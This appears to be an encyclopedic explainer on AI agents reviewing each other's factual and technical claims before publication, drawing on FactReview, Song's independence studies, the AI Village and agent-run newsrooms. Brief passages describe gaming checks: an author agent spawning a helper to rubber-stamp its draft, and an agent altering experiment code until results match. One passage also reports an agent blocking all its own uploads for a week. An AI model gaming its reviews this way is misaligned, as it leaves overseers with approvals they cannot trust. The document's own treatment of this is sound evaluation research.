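# Peer review among AI agents: checking factual and technical claims before publication

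## What it means for one AI agent to review another's claims

Peer review among AI agents is a step in automated writing and research in which one AI system checks the statements in another's draft before publication. The name comes from scientific journals, but the AI reviewer only has to find out whether the statements are true, while a journal referee also judges whether a paper is new and important.

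An agent here is a language model that works in steps, uses tools such as a browser or a command line, and can pass messages or files to other agents. The model only takes in text or images and returns text. A surrounding program turns it into an agent by repeatedly sending it a description of the situation and a list of tools, carrying out whichever action the model picks, and returning the result. The author agent writes the draft, and the reviewer agent checks it claim by claim and reports errors. A claim is a single statement that someone can check and find true or false, such as "the first paper on transformers appeared in 2017", so an opinion like "transformers are elegant" doesn't count.

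In review before publication, the reviewer checks a draft while the author agent can still change it, and a rule called the publication gate then determines whether the draft may go out. *EviGraph* (2026) describes an autonomous research system with a strict gate. The system releases a draft only when the reviewer agent reports no issues and a separate validator can match every substantive claim and reported value to its recorded origin. If a blocking issue remains after the last permitted round, the run ends as "Incomplete" and produces no final paper. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (Fujimura, 2026) describes a system in which a reviewer from another model family also reruns the study from its records before the author agent revises the paper. In other cases, people still do the last check. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) reports that human researchers verified and edited an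 agent-assisted manuscript before submitting it to a conference.

Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists’ outputs ‘less novel’ than human work* reports on 936 AI agents that worked for 12 weeks, typically on one study each, and critiqued each other's work. The agents often publicly retracted mistaken claims before publication, but the researchers who analysed the project concluded that interaction among agents did not by itself ensure rigour.

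In an invented example, an author agent drafts a short explainer about language models and writes that the computation required for standard attention grows linearly with the length of the text. Attention is the operation by which a model relates each token (a word or a piece of a word) to the other tokens. Standard attention compares every token with every other, so a text of *n* tokens needs on the order of *n*² comparisons, or about a million for a thousand tokens and about four million for two thousand. The computation therefore grows quadratically, and the sentence is false. The mistake is plausible because researchers have built variants of attention whose computation does grow linearly, and an author agent can easily attribute that property to the standard form. In its report, the reviewer agent quotes the sentence, points out that doubling the text roughly quadruples the computation,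 and proposes changing "linearly" to "quadratically".

### Four procedures that resemble review

In self-correction, a model rereads its own answer and revises it. *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023) describes an early version in which one model writes an output, writes feedback on it, and rewrites it, for up to four rounds. Scores rose on most of the seven tasks tested, and GPT-4 went from 27.3% to 36.0% on making code run faster. Scores on mathematical reasoning rose by only 0 to 0.2 percentage points. Madaan and colleagues attribute this to the model's inability to tell whether an answer contained an error. In 94% of instances, ChatGPT's feedback was that everything looked good. When an outside source could identify wrong answers, the gain exceeded five points. These results are for models from 2023, but they isolate the ability to detect errors, which a reviewer of factual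 claims needs most.

Majority voting involves no criticism. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022) introduced it in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* as a way to sample many answers to one question from a single model and keep the most frequent. Sampling 40 answers per question raised PaLM-540B's accuracy on a set of grade-school mathematics problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The method needs answers that can be counted, such as numbers or multiple-choice letters. To apply it to a nine-hundred-word explainer, someone would first have to split the text into claims and put each one to a vote.

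Debate between agents is an older approach, and its founding results come from a model several generations old. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2024) had several copies of a model answer the same question, read one another's answers and update their own over repeated rounds until they converged. With three agents and two rounds, GPT-3.5 reached 81.8% on arithmetic, compared with 67.0% for a single agent and 75.0% for majority voting. Review differs from debate in that a reviewer agent need not produce its own draft or reach agreement with the agent whose claims it checks.

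A model judge scores or ranks outputs, which is useful for comparing systems. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, cites Zheng and colleagues (2023) among the early work on the practice. Madaan and colleagues used GPT-4 as a judge and report that its preferences correlated with those of people at 68% to 82% on three tasks. But a judge's preference does not establish whether a claim is true, and the attention explainer's author agent could not tell from a score of seven out of ten which sentence to change.

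The reviewer agent may run on the same model as the author agent, which makes review harder to distinguish from self-correction. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, distinguishes them by whether the check takes place in the conversation that produced the draft. In fresh-session review, the same model checks the draft in a new session that does not include that conversation. In cross-model review, a different model checks the draft. The later section "What makes a reviewer independent of the author" covers experiments on how much independence each arrangement provides.

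### Scoring a reviewer

Suppose that author agents have written 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true and 50 false. A reviewer agent finds 25 of the false ones and also objects to 95 of the true ones, so it raises 120 objections in all. Its recall, the share of real errors that it finds, is 25/50, or 50%. Its precision, the share of its objections that point to real errors, is 25/120, or about 21%. Each of the other 95 objections is a false alarm, an objection to a claim that is in fact correct. Researchers often combine recall and precision into a single score, F1, which is their harmonic mean:

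F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

This reviewer's F1 is about 29%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, so it stays near the lower of the two, and some simplistic strategies score poorly. For example, an agent that objected to all 1,000 claims would have 100% recall but only 5% precision, giving it an F1 below 10%.

Computing recall, precision or F1 requires knowing where the errors are, so researchers often plant them. Song put five errors into each of 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and had Claude Opus 4.6 review them. In fresh sessions, the model's average recall was 27.1%, its precision 31.5% and its F1 28.6%. These are rough figures from a single-author preprint whose stored records do not include the raw model output. The scoring also counts a finding that matches no planted error as a false alarm, even if it identifies a real flaw. Measured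 precision can therefore be too low, a bias that is hard to avoid with planted errors.

F1 gives precision and recall equal weight, but a publisher may want to weight them differently. If a reviewer flags a true sentence and somebody catches the mistake, the only loss is some time, whereas an error the reviewer misses reaches readers.

### What an approval is worth

Readers never see the objections. They see the claims that passed, and the number that matters to them is the probability that such a claim is true. Bayes' rule gives it. Keep the same reviewer agent: 95% of the claims are true, the agent finds half of the false ones, and it wrongly flags 10% of the true ones. The probability that a claim is true and passes is 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. The probability that it is false and passes anyway is 0.05 × 0.50 = 0.025. Together 0.880 of all claims pass, so

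P(true | passed) = 0.855 / 0.880 ≈ 0.972.

Approval raises the probability that a claim is true from 95% to about 97.2%, so the share of false claims falls from 5% to 2.8%. The gain per claim is small, but it adds up over a text. If errors are independent, a draft with 20 claims has a 36% chance of containing no false claims before review, and a 56% chance once all 20 have been approved.

The same sum in odds makes it easier to see where the gain comes from. Before review the odds that a claim is true are 19 to 1. Approval multiplies them by

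(1 − false-alarm rate) / (1 − recall),

where the false-alarm rate is the share of true claims that the reviewer flags. Here the multiplier is 0.90/0.50 = 1.8, and the odds become about 34 to 1. Raise recall to 90% and the multiplier is 9, which puts the probability at 99.4%. Get rid of every false alarm instead, with recall still at 50%, and the multiplier only reaches 2, for a probability of 97.4%. So the value of an approval depends mostly on recall. An agent that approves everything has a multiplier of exactly 1, and its "no errors found" is worth nothing, however thorough it sounds.

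### Four premises

This calculation assumes the reviewer's 50% and 10% figures are correct, and it covers only the claims that pass review. The broader argument that agent review makes a published text more credible depends on four premises.

1. **The reviewer agent does not share the author agent's blind spots.** A recall of 50% on errors in general is no help if the reviewer misses exactly the errors that this author makes. Two models have correlated errors when they make, or miss, errors together more often than chance would give. If training has left both models with the belief that standard attention is linear, the objection never comes.

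2. **The reviewer agent can detect the error from what it is shown.** An agent can find the attention error by counting comparisons. It cannot find a mistyped benchmark score that way; for that it needs the results file or a tool that can fetch it. The prompt for the paper reviewer in *EviGraph* tells the model to treat the supplied literature and experimental artifacts as authoritative and to use no outside knowledge. Such a reviewer can catch a draft that departs from its records. An error in the records themselves lies outside its task.

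3. **The system handles objections so that they remove more errors than they add.** Of the 120 objections in the example above, 95 were mistaken. Suppose the author agent gave way to all of them, fixed the 25 real errors, and turned 95 true claims into false ones. The 1,000 claims would then contain 120 errors, the 95 new ones and the 25 that the reviewer missed, where the unreviewed drafts had 50.

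4. **The correction lasts.** Agents often work from shared memory, stored text that several agents, or later sessions of one agent, read and write. If a note there still has attention growing linearly, the next explainer can repeat the error that the reviewer agent removed from this one, a problem that "How to keep a corrected claim from returning" takes up.

Each of the premises can fail on its own. A reviewer agent that catches nearly every error does little good if the author agent ignores it. When the author agent does handle an objection well, it fixes one document but leaves the false note in the file.

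### A field setting: the AI Village

Some of the evidence on these premises comes from experiments with planted errors, and some from watching agents at work. One source of observations is the AI Village, a public project that the research initiative AI Digest launched in April 2025. Agents built on models from several developers, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, share a group chat and pursue goals such as organising an event or raising money for charity. Each has its own computer with internet access. According to Binksmith, in *How the AI Village works*, the program prompts an agent after every 40 actions to write down what it wants to remember. The agent then starts a new session with those notes, which it condenses when they grow too long. The operators intervene rarely, sending perhaps one to four steering messages a week, though agents need human approval before they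 contact people who have not written to them first. The project began with four agents and had more than 15, running four hours a day, when Binksmith counted them in June 2026. Kozobarich, in *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, gives 27 agents and eight hours, apparently a later count. Kozobarich, who followed the project as an outside observer, calls it closer to a field site than to a controlled experiment. The models, goals and number of agents change over time, and there is no comparison group. An incident in the Village can therefore show that a failure happens among working agents, but not how often, and it seldom isolates a cause.

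## How a review step works, from draft to publication

An author agent has finished a nine-hundred-word explainer on attention with about twenty checkable claims. The designer of the review step has to decide which sentences the reviewer agent checks, what it may consult, and what happens to a claim it can neither confirm nor refute. In *FactReview*, Yue, Ouyang and colleagues (2026) describe a system that makes these choices for machine-learning papers, and they measured the drawbacks of several of them. The system reads a paper, along with its code if public, and gives a human referee a verdict on each claim. They tested it on 300 papers whose claims people had annotated.

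### Splitting the draft and choosing what to check

Suppose the explainer contains the sentence "The transformer, introduced in 2017, relies on attention, whose computation grows linearly with the length of the text." No single verdict fits this sentence, because the date is correct and the growth rate is wrong. FactReview splits a statement whenever its parts need different evidence or could receive different verdicts. This sentence becomes three claims, covering the date, the reliance on attention, and the growth rate.

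The last of these has to make sense on its own, so it becomes "the computation of standard attention grows linearly with the length of the text". Without the word "standard", the reviewer may think of variants whose computation does grow linearly and approve the claim. To guard against such losses, FactReview stores the original passage with each claim and checks that the passage occurs in the paper.

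Splitting a paper into small claims makes a lot of work, and one paper on generating 3D city scenes yielded 116 of them. But a claim missing from the list won't be checked. Ten graduate students who listed the claims in 36 papers found 68.3% of them on average, and FactReview found 88.1%. Both figures are probably too high, because they were measured against a combined list of the students' and FactReview's claims, which leaves out any claim that both missed.

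Checking everything is rarely worth the money. If *p* is the probability that a claim is false, *r* the reviewer's recall, *L* the loss from publishing the error and *c* the cost of the check, then the check pays when

*p* × *r* × *L* > *c*.

With the 5% error rate and 50% recall of the earlier example, a check is worth running only if it costs less than a fortieth of the loss it might prevent, and false alarms lower that limit further. FactReview retrains a model only to check core claims, which are those the paper's main contribution rests on, and only if the retraining fits the budget. Yue and colleagues tried a longer checklist that covered more secondary claims on the same budget. The share of problem claims the system flagged rose by 1.3 percentage points, but the share of sound claims it could confirm fell by 1.5 points.

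It is also safer to have the reviewer agent choose which claims to review, or to use a fixed rule such as "check every number, date, citation and growth rate". An author agent will tend to pick the claims it is unsure of and skip those it is confident about, such as the one containing "linearly".

### What the reviewer may consult

The easiest source to use is the model's own knowledge and reasoning. The model can check the growth rate this way, because if every token is compared with every token, including itself, going from four tokens to eight raises the number of comparisons from 16 to 64.

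Searching the literature costs more but also finds more problems. FactReview has separate agents for literature, derivations, code and experimental design. It spends an average of $3.20 per paper on model calls, of which $1.17 goes to comparing the paper with the literature, more than any other item. Removing the literature agent cut detection of problem claims by 14.6 percentage points, more than removing any other agent did. Search can also return irrelevant papers. For example, a query about linear attention brings up papers on the linear variants, and the reviewer agent has to notice that they describe a different operation.

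Sometimes the right page exists but the agent can't open it. The newsletter Agents of Influence describes this problem with a bot its author built to draft corrections to election rumours. State and local government sites frequently block automated retrieval, so the bot has to wait until a journalist or fact-checker repeats the information elsewhere. Until then, the honest verdict is "cannot tell", which reflects the bot's access to the web more than the state of the evidence.

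Running code is the most expensive option. For the 14 papers on which FactReview completed at least one experiment, the average total was $14.40, of which $10.30 paid for computing. Only 28 of the 300 papers had code at all, and only 8 produced a result that the system could use. One reason is a strict matching rule. A result *o* counts as evidence on a claim *c* only if

(*d*ₒ, *m*ₒ, *θ*ₒ) = (*d*꜀, *m*꜀, *θ*꜀),

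that is, if the dataset, the metric and the model in the run are the same as in the claim.

The explainer shows why the rule is useful. Suppose the author agent added "In our test, doubling the text doubled the running time" to support its claim about attention, and the reviewer agent repeats the test on a whole transformer and also sees the time roughly double. This result doesn't show that attention's running time grows linearly, because the test timed the whole model. In a typical transformer layer, where *d* numbers represent each token, relating *n* tokens to one another takes about 2*n*²*d* multiplications and the rest of the layer takes about 12*nd*². With *d* = 4,096 and *n* = 1,000, the first part is only about 4% of the total. Doubling the text quadruples that part and doubles the rest, so the total grows by a factor of about 2.08.

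When a run fails, FactReview's execution agent may correct software dependencies, file paths and launch settings, but it may not change the experiment itself. Without that restriction, an agent could keep changing the code until the results matched the paper.

Running a paper's code can also reveal problems that aren't visible in its text. The city-scene paper claimed that written instructions control how the result looks. The agent ran the same scene with the instruction "university campus" and then with "industrial district", and the program passed identical descriptions to the renderer both times. A simpler reviewer, which judged the paper in one model call without running anything, had accepted the claim.

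### The verdict

A verdict has to identify a passage in the draft and cite evidence, or the author agent can't act on it. The reviewer needs at least three labels: supported, contradicted and "cannot tell". FactReview uses four, splitting "cannot tell" into cases where the reviewer has a specific doubt that the author could clear up and cases where it has too little information to judge.

| Verdict | When FactReview assigns it | A claim from the explainer |
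|---|---|---|
| Supported | The evidence covers the claim as stated | "The transformer was introduced in 2017" |
| Flawed | No reasonable explanation would change the conclusion | "The computation of standard attention grows linearly" |
| Questioned | The author could resolve the doubt, or the evidence is equally strong on both sides | "In our test, doubling the text doubled the running time", where the log doesn't name the model |
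| Unverified | The evidence is too thin for any of the other verdicts | "Most users never notice the slowdown", with no source |

In FactReview, a language model judges whether each piece of evidence is sufficient and whether it supports or contradicts the claim. An ordinary program then applies fixed rules to turn those judgments into a verdict. To test whether the program was needed, Yue and colleagues gave a language model the same claims, evidence and judgments, along with the complete rules, and let it choose the verdicts. The share of problem claims rated Supported rose from 6.8% to 12.4%. A good part of the leniency in the model's verdicts therefore came from the last step, and a few lines of code can prevent that.

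A reviewer that often answers "cannot tell" isn't necessarily a bad one. The graduate students left 53.6% of the claims they had listed Unverified.

### Revising, contesting and settling disputes

The author agent now has a report with one Flawed claim, one Questioned and one Unverified. If it must accept every objection, the process is quick, but each false alarm damages a correct sentence. If it may dismiss objections at will, a confident author agent will keep its errors. A rule in between lets it contest an objection only by producing evidence, such as a calculation, a passage or a log. That costs at least one more exchange. ("When the reviewer is wrong" deals with how well agents handle mistaken objections.)

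Here the author agent contests the first objection and cites a paper on attention whose computation grows linearly. The reviewer agent replies that the paper concerns a variant, while the explainer is about the standard form. The author agent concedes and writes: "The computation of standard attention grows quadratically, so doubling the text makes the model four times slower." The claim about attention is now right, but the claim about the model is a new error, since the whole model in the calculation above does only about 2.08 times the work. A reviewer agent that just looks for the word "quadratically" will miss it. Each changed sentence should therefore go back through the process as new claims, which adds another check.

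If the two agents still disagree, the best way to settle the dispute is a test whose result doesn't depend on either agent's opinion, such as counting comparisons for four tokens and for eight. Many disputes have no such test. A third agent could decide them quickly and cheaply, but it may share the misconception, while a person is slower and may not know the subject. FactReview doesn't argue with authors. When the evidence is evenly balanced, it presents both sides and leaves the decision to the human referee.

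### Gates that block and reviews that advise

A blocking gate keeps the text unpublished until it meets a condition. An advisory review produces a report, and somebody else decides what to do with it. FactReview is advisory and doesn't recommend accepting or rejecting a paper.

An advisory review can greatly help a person who has the authority to act on it. Yue and colleagues had the students review papers with and without help. Without help, they found 5.6 of the known issues per paper in 95.6 minutes. With a FactReview report they found 9.4 in 24.8 minutes, and with a report from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, they found 7.1 in 33.7 minutes. These results probably overstate FactReview's benefit, because the times exclude the writing of its reports and the list of known issues was developed from claims that its own pipeline had proposed and annotators then corrected. When no person reads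 the report, an advisory review leaves the decision to the agent that wrote the draft, which already treats the draft as correct.

A gate also needs a standard of evidence, and FactReview defines three levels for the label Supported. If *m* checks apply to a claim and *n* of them find sufficient support, the lenient level requires *n* ≥ 1, the moderate level requires *n* to be at least two thirds of *m*, and the strict level requires *n* = *m*. At every level, an unresolved contradiction also rules out the label. FactReview confirmed 84.7% of the sound claims and wrongly confirmed 10.4% of the problem claims at the lenient level, compared with 77.6% and 6.8% at the moderate level. By the odds calculation from the previous section, approval multiplies the odds that a claim is sound by 0.847/0.104, or about 8, at the lenient level and by 0.776/0.068, or about 11, at the moderate level. Codex,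 with the same instructions and budget, confirmed 81.7% of the sound claims and 15.3% of the problem claims, a multiplier of about 5.

How the gate treats "cannot tell" verdicts greatly affects how many false claims pass. In the earlier example of 1,000 claims, 50 of them false, a gate that admits only Supported claims would pass about 3 false ones, assuming for illustration that the moderate rates from research papers apply. A gate that stops only Flawed and Questioned claims, and so admits Unverified ones, would pass about 12, because FactReview flags 76.4% of the problem claims and leaves most of the others Unverified.

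The stricter gate would hold back about 213 of the 950 true claims. If the verdicts were independent, a text of 20 true claims would have less than a 1% chance of passing whole at the first attempt. So the gate is workable only if the author agent has options for handling a claim that nobody can confirm. It can look for better evidence, narrow the claim to what the evidence covers, attribute it to its source, or cut it. It can also publish the claim with a visible note that it is unconfirmed, provided that readers could not come to harm by relying on it. In the explainer, the agent can cut "Most users never notice the slowdown", but it can't cut the growth rate, which is what the explainer is about. If the growth rate had stayed unresolved, the whole text should have waited for a person.

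The process also needs a stopping point. Of the 56 experiments that FactReview planned, 24 worked without repair, and three rounds of repair added 7, 4 and 1 more. Those were repairs to code, but the shrinking gains are a good reason to cap rounds of text revision too. FactReview also stops after 60 minutes or 10 million tokens on a paper, and any claims still unresolved stay Unverified. If running out of time counted as approval, the hardest claims to check would pass most easily. The EviGraph system applies the same idea to a whole draft when it ends a run as "Incomplete".

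The attention explainer needs two rounds of review. The author agent finds the log of its timing test and names the model, deletes the sentence about users, and drops the clause saying the model is four times slower. Every remaining claim is then Supported, so the explainer can be published.

### One reviewer, specialists, or mutual review

The process described so far uses one reviewer agent for all the checking. This takes the least compute and is the easiest to audit, since every verdict comes from the same agent. But the same model has to check dates, growth rates and log files, and no other reviewer makes up for gaps in its knowledge.

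A second arrangement assigns different kinds of claim to different agents, and a coordinator combines their reports. FactReview's four evidence agents work this way. In *Automated Textbook Auditing with Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Cristescu, Dumitran and colleagues describe a smaller version that audits school textbooks already in print. A factual agent and a technical agent read each chapter, and a judge agent then discards the objections it considers false alarms before a person sees the rest. On a 283-page Romanian computer science textbook, the system reported 56 technical problems. An expert confirmed 35 of them, called 13 debatable and rejected 8. The expert confirmed all 18 reported syntax errors but only 8 of the 18 reported contradictions.

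The coordinator is also the weak point. Cristescu and colleagues acknowledge that their judge agent can reject valid objections, and that the human editor never sees the ones it rejects. If a technical agent objected to "linearly" and the judge agent dismissed the objection, the editor's report would not mention it. Keeping the rejected objections in an appendix would take little work.

In mutual review, every agent both writes answers and rates them. *Let Large Language Models Judge Each Other* (Zhan, Zhou and Zhang, 2026) tested this on medical questions using five fairly small models, with 7 to about 20 billion parameters. Each model reasoned its way to an answer, then scored every answer, including its own, from 0 to 5 for correctness and soundness of reasoning. The system adopted the answer with the highest combined score. The reviewers had no outside sources and did not know the correct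 answers.

The questions came from a Spanish set of health-profession exams (244 questions), the United States medical licensing exam (1,273), and a set of yes/no/maybe questions about research abstracts (500). The accuracies below are averages over the three sets.

| Method | Best model or combination | All five models | Model calls per question with five models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 0.777 | – | 1 |
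| Majority voting | 0.788 | 0.754 | 5 |
| Mutual review | 0.820 | 0.814 | 30 |

The column for all five models is the fairer comparison. For smaller groups, the researchers tried every combination and chose the best by their results on the test questions, which favours whichever method got lucky. With all five there was only one combination, and mutual review still beat voting by six points. The weakest model, a DeepSeek model that was right only 43.7% of the time alone, lowered the accuracy of voting because its vote counted as much as the others. Under mutual review, adding that model to a group of three raised accuracy from 81.6% to 82.0%, though a difference that small may be chance. Zhan and colleagues also warn that the test questions may have been in the models' training data.

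The number of calls grows quickly with the size of the group. *N* agents produce *N* answers and *N*² ratings, so five agents need 30 calls, while voting needs 5. In about 15% of cases the top scores were tied, and the system took whichever answer came first.

Using such scores as a pass mark would be a mistake. On the rubric, 3 means a correct answer with minor flaws, yet the DeepSeek model averaged 3.2 while giving wrong answers more often than right ones. The scores were good for ranking the models but less reliable for judging whether an answer was correct.

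Mutual review also selects among answers but does not correct them, which suits a multiple-choice exam. If five agents each wrote an explainer on attention, the best-rated one might have the growth rate right and the date wrong, while another had the reverse. Choosing one whole text could not combine the correct parts of both. For a long text, reviewers would have to rate individual claims, and somebody would still have to make the corrections.

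### Review before publication in practice

Agents in the AI Village have tried advisory review of one another's work. AI Digest's *Run your own Youtube channel!* (2026) describes a week in May 2026 when the operators asked each agent to publish between one and ten videos, emphasising quality. Several agents uploaded ten on the first day. After an operator complained and limited uploads to one a day, the agents began to criticise one another's videos in detail. Claude Opus 4.7 wrote scene-by-scene notes. Comments on Gemini 3.1 Pro's video about how a model produces a single token covered colliding labels, dead air at the end, and caveats on random sampling, only the last of which concerns a technical claim.

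Nothing in AI Digest's account suggests that a critic could stop another agent's upload. GPT-5.5 did block its own uploads, treating "cannot tell" as "do not publish". It published nothing all week because it had not finished checking the audio and captions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the account, a summary that carries a warning that it may contain inaccuracies. The account credits the critiques with improving the videos but includes no measurement of how accurate the critiques were.

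The Italian news site Redazione Zero goes further and lets models block articles, with no human check before publication. Gretel Kahn described it in *Inside the rise of AI-native newsrooms run by autonomous agents*, a report for the Reuters Institute, a journalism research centre at Oxford. According to Arab48's Arabic summary, *الذكاء الاصطناعي يدخل غرف التحرير* (2026), two agents running on models from Anthropic and OpenAI gather news independently each morning. They write under a public editorial charter, and separate checking systems look for errors and block articles that break the rules. An article normally needs two independent sources, and the site doesn't cover crime or the courts or give medical advice. The Russian site 72news.ru adds that the checking models block a text when they have doubts, so "cannot tell" is again a reason not to publish.

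People get involved after publication. The site promises to answer readers' objections within 48 hours, and its publisher, software developer Emilio Salmeri, decides on corrections and withdrawals himself. Kahn's report is based on interviews with the people who run such projects, so the description is largely Salmeri's own. Neither summary gives an error rate for the articles or the checkers.

The same goes for the other newsrooms in the report. The Croatian local news service Moj Kraj publishes only 20 to 30 of roughly 100 drafts a day, after automatic checks. The checks do block drafts, but without knowing what was wrong with those drafts, we can't tell whether they block the right ones. The founder of the American site RuntimeWire sets rules against publishing on weak evidence. In the case that both summaries describe, he approved the story himself, and it went out about six minutes after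 he had put a conference transcript into his system.

Agents of Influence describes an election bot that writes for Community Notes, the programme through which users of X attach corrections to posts. Several models sort the requests, draft notes and check one another's work. The bot's builder then approves each note before it goes to human raters. The note appears under the post only if enough raters with differing perspectives agree that it is fair and accurate.

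Agreement of this kind doesn't guarantee accuracy. The builder says about 87% of all notes never get enough ratings for a decision either way. When a false rumour about a politician's health spread, users and bots proposed more than a hundred notes on the most prominent posts, and only about 2% had reached "Helpful" status when the builder looked. The bot's notes on harmless subjects, such as the causes of body odour, do well, but raters are hostile to its notes on the safety of COVID vaccines. The newsletter covers these ratings in some detail but gives no figure for how many errors the models catch in one another's drafts.

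## What makes a reviewer independent of the author

Redazione Zero runs its two news agents on models from different companies, and the builder of the election bot has several models check one another's drafts. The extra models are worth paying for only if they catch errors the first one missed. In terms of the four premises, the reviewer agent must not share the author agent's blind spots. How likely they are to share blind spots depends on what else they have in common: a conversation, a record of earlier reviews, a chain of command, the model itself, or the request that started the work.

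### Kinds of independence

A reviewer has independence of context when it can't see the conversation that produced the draft. Suppose the author agent, while planning the attention explainer, wrote in its notes that it would describe attention as a linear operation. If the same session reviews the draft, those notes are still part of its input, and the word "linearly" is consistent with them. Fresh-session review and cross-model review both provide independence of context, as long as nobody pastes the conversation into the prompt.

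A reviewer is independent of earlier rounds if it hasn't seen a previous review of the same draft. A reviewer that reads "Round 1: no problems in the section on attention" may spend its effort on other sections.

A reviewer has an independent role if it takes its instructions from the designer of the review step rather than from the author. Without this independence, an author agent can start a helper agent, tell it to confirm that the draft is ready, and get that confirmation.

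A reviewer has independence of model when it runs on a different model from the author, usually one from another developer. Only this kind of independence changes what the reviewer has learned about attention, though the difference may be small, because two developers can train on many of the same web pages.

The designer can also withhold the original request from the reviewer agent. Suppose a user had typed "Explain briefly why attention scales linearly." A reviewer agent that reads this request sees that the draft does as asked, and may take linear growth as given. Without the request, it has only the draft's claim to judge, but it can't tell whether the draft answers the question. If the user had asked about attention in image models, an accurate explanation of attention in text models would pass. The reviewer agent should still receive the evidence, because it needs the log to check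 the timing test.

### Song's two studies

Two linked studies by Song, which supplied the recall and precision figures in the first section, compare these arrangements most directly. The 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts, ten of each, are in Korean. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote them, then planted the 150 errors in separate sessions. In one error, a script credited the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools, to OpenAI instead of Anthropic. In another, a function for counting business days skipped Sundays but counted Saturdays.

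In the first study, Song had Claude review every text three times under each of four arrangements, for a total of 360 reviews. The second study reused those reviews and added 540 by three outside models (OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash), each with and without the original request. The table covers 856 of the 900 reviews, as Song excluded 44. Song scored each review separately and then averaged the scores, so the F1 column differs slightly from the harmonic mean of the other two columns.

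| Reviewer | What it saw besides the draft | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | The request | 28.6% | 38.4% | 32.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | Nothing | 27.5% | 39.8% | 32.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Nothing | 29.2% | 29.3% | 29.0% |
| Claude, fresh session | Nothing | 31.5% | 27.1% | 28.6% |
| Claude, same session | The whole conversation | 26.2% | 28.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Nothing | 34.2% | 23.9% | 27.0% |
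| Gemini 2.5 Pro | The request | 30.6% | 24.9% | 26.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | The request | 35.1% | 20.0% | 24.0% |
| Claude, helper in a new session | The request | 27.4% | 21.8% | 23.8% |
| Claude, same session, second review | The conversation and its first review | 21.0% | 22.7% | 21.7% |

Song compared a review in a fresh session with nine other arrangements. The only statistically significant difference was with a second review in the old session, which scored 21.7% to the fresh session's 28.6%. A single review in the old session scored 27.1%, and its difference from the fresh session could be due to chance.

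The first version of Song's earlier paper claimed more. Song later found that the fresh session came first in only one of three runs, with an F1 of 37.2% in that run and 25.0% and 23.7% in the others. Song also dropped one of the three same-session runs. The script that wrote its result files already contained 92% of the error descriptions, word for word, so Song couldn't confirm that a model had produced them. With that run included, the fresh session's lead over a single same-session review would have counted as significant. Song calls the remaining same-model records unverified.

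Language also complicates the comparison. Reviews in the old session were in Korean, like the conversation before them, while many fresh sessions switched to English. English may help the model reason, which would favor the fresh sessions. But a program matched findings to planted errors partly by comparing keywords with Korean descriptions, so it may have missed valid findings in English. Nobody knows which effect is larger. The program also credited findings that cited the right line but described a different problem, and Song didn't check the matches by hand.

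Still, a fresh session adds little compute. Song puts a review at about 5,000 tokens and a typical production conversation at more than 50,000. Keeping the old conversation may also do harm. Song cites Tsui (2026), in which 14 open models often failed to correct errors in their own output but corrected identical errors presented as someone else's. A new session removes the sign that the text is the model's own, but the draft remains. *Contextual Drag* (2026) raises the possibility that a draft can influence a model's later reasoning even after the model has correctly judged an error in it.

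The evidence on withholding the request is weaker. When reviewers didn't see the request, F1 rose by 3.0 points for Gemini 2.5 Flash and by 2.2 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and fell by 0.2 for GPT-5.4. Song didn't test these differences for significance. Flash's gain leaves out failed sessions, and shrinks to 0.9 points if they count as reviews that found nothing. Claude scored 4.8 points higher in a fresh session without the request than as a helper that had it, a difference just short of statistical significance. Withholding the request may improve reviews, but someone else should then check that the draft does what the user wanted.

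### Looking twice

If one fresh review finds about a quarter of the errors, a second might find more. *More Rounds, More Noise* (Song, 2026) tested this on the same 30 texts. In one arrangement, the second reviewer saw the first reviewer's questions and the author's answers. In another, it saw only the text, as the first reviewer had.

| | Recall | False alarms per text | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One review | 52.9% | 5.2 | 37.6% |
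| Second review with questions and answers | 60.7% | 8.5 | 30.3% |
| Second review from scratch | 62.0% | 9.7 | 26.3% |

The scores are higher than in the other studies because Song changed the matching program, so these scores should only be compared with others in this table. Both kinds of second review found a few more errors but raised many more false alarms.

Song's explanation, that a reviewer asked to look again feels pressure to report something and invents problems, may be right where the second reviewer knew about the first round. It can't explain the reviews from scratch, in which the second reviewer didn't know there had been a first. In those, Song counted 18.4 findings per text across both reviews, close to the 18.6 expected from two ordinary reviews at 9.3 each. Of these, 5.6 repeated an error already found, and the scoring counts repeats against precision. On average, the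 second review found another 0.43 real errors per text and raised about ten times as many false alarms. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how easily somebody can dismiss a false alarm, which "When the reviewer is wrong" discusses.

Another open choice is whether the second reviewer should see the first one's findings. Kwon (2026), in *We Fixed the Scorer First, and Cluster Correction Killed Our Own Planted-Defect*, had models from different families review eight pieces of code, each with a planted defect, three times over. The second pass added three defects when it could see the other model's list and two when it couldn't, so the list made no visible difference. The two passes together found the defect in 18 of 24 runs with the list and 22 of 24 without it, but that gap was already there after the first pass, when the two setups had used identical prompts and found 15 and 20 defects.

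Kwon's paper also shows how small studies with planted errors can mislead. A single pass found 14 of 24 defects, and a standard test comparing 22 with 14 gives a *p*-value of 0.017, which many authors would have published as a discovery. But the 24 runs were eight cases repeated three times, and a model that misses a defect once will often miss it again. When Kwon treated each case rather than each run as the unit, the *p*-value rose to 0.0625.

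### Giving the reviewer a different job

Giving reviewers different titles doesn't make them independent if each one starts from the previous agent's verdict. In a pilot that Song describes, a verifier and then a director could read the conclusions of the agents before them, and both only confirmed those conclusions.

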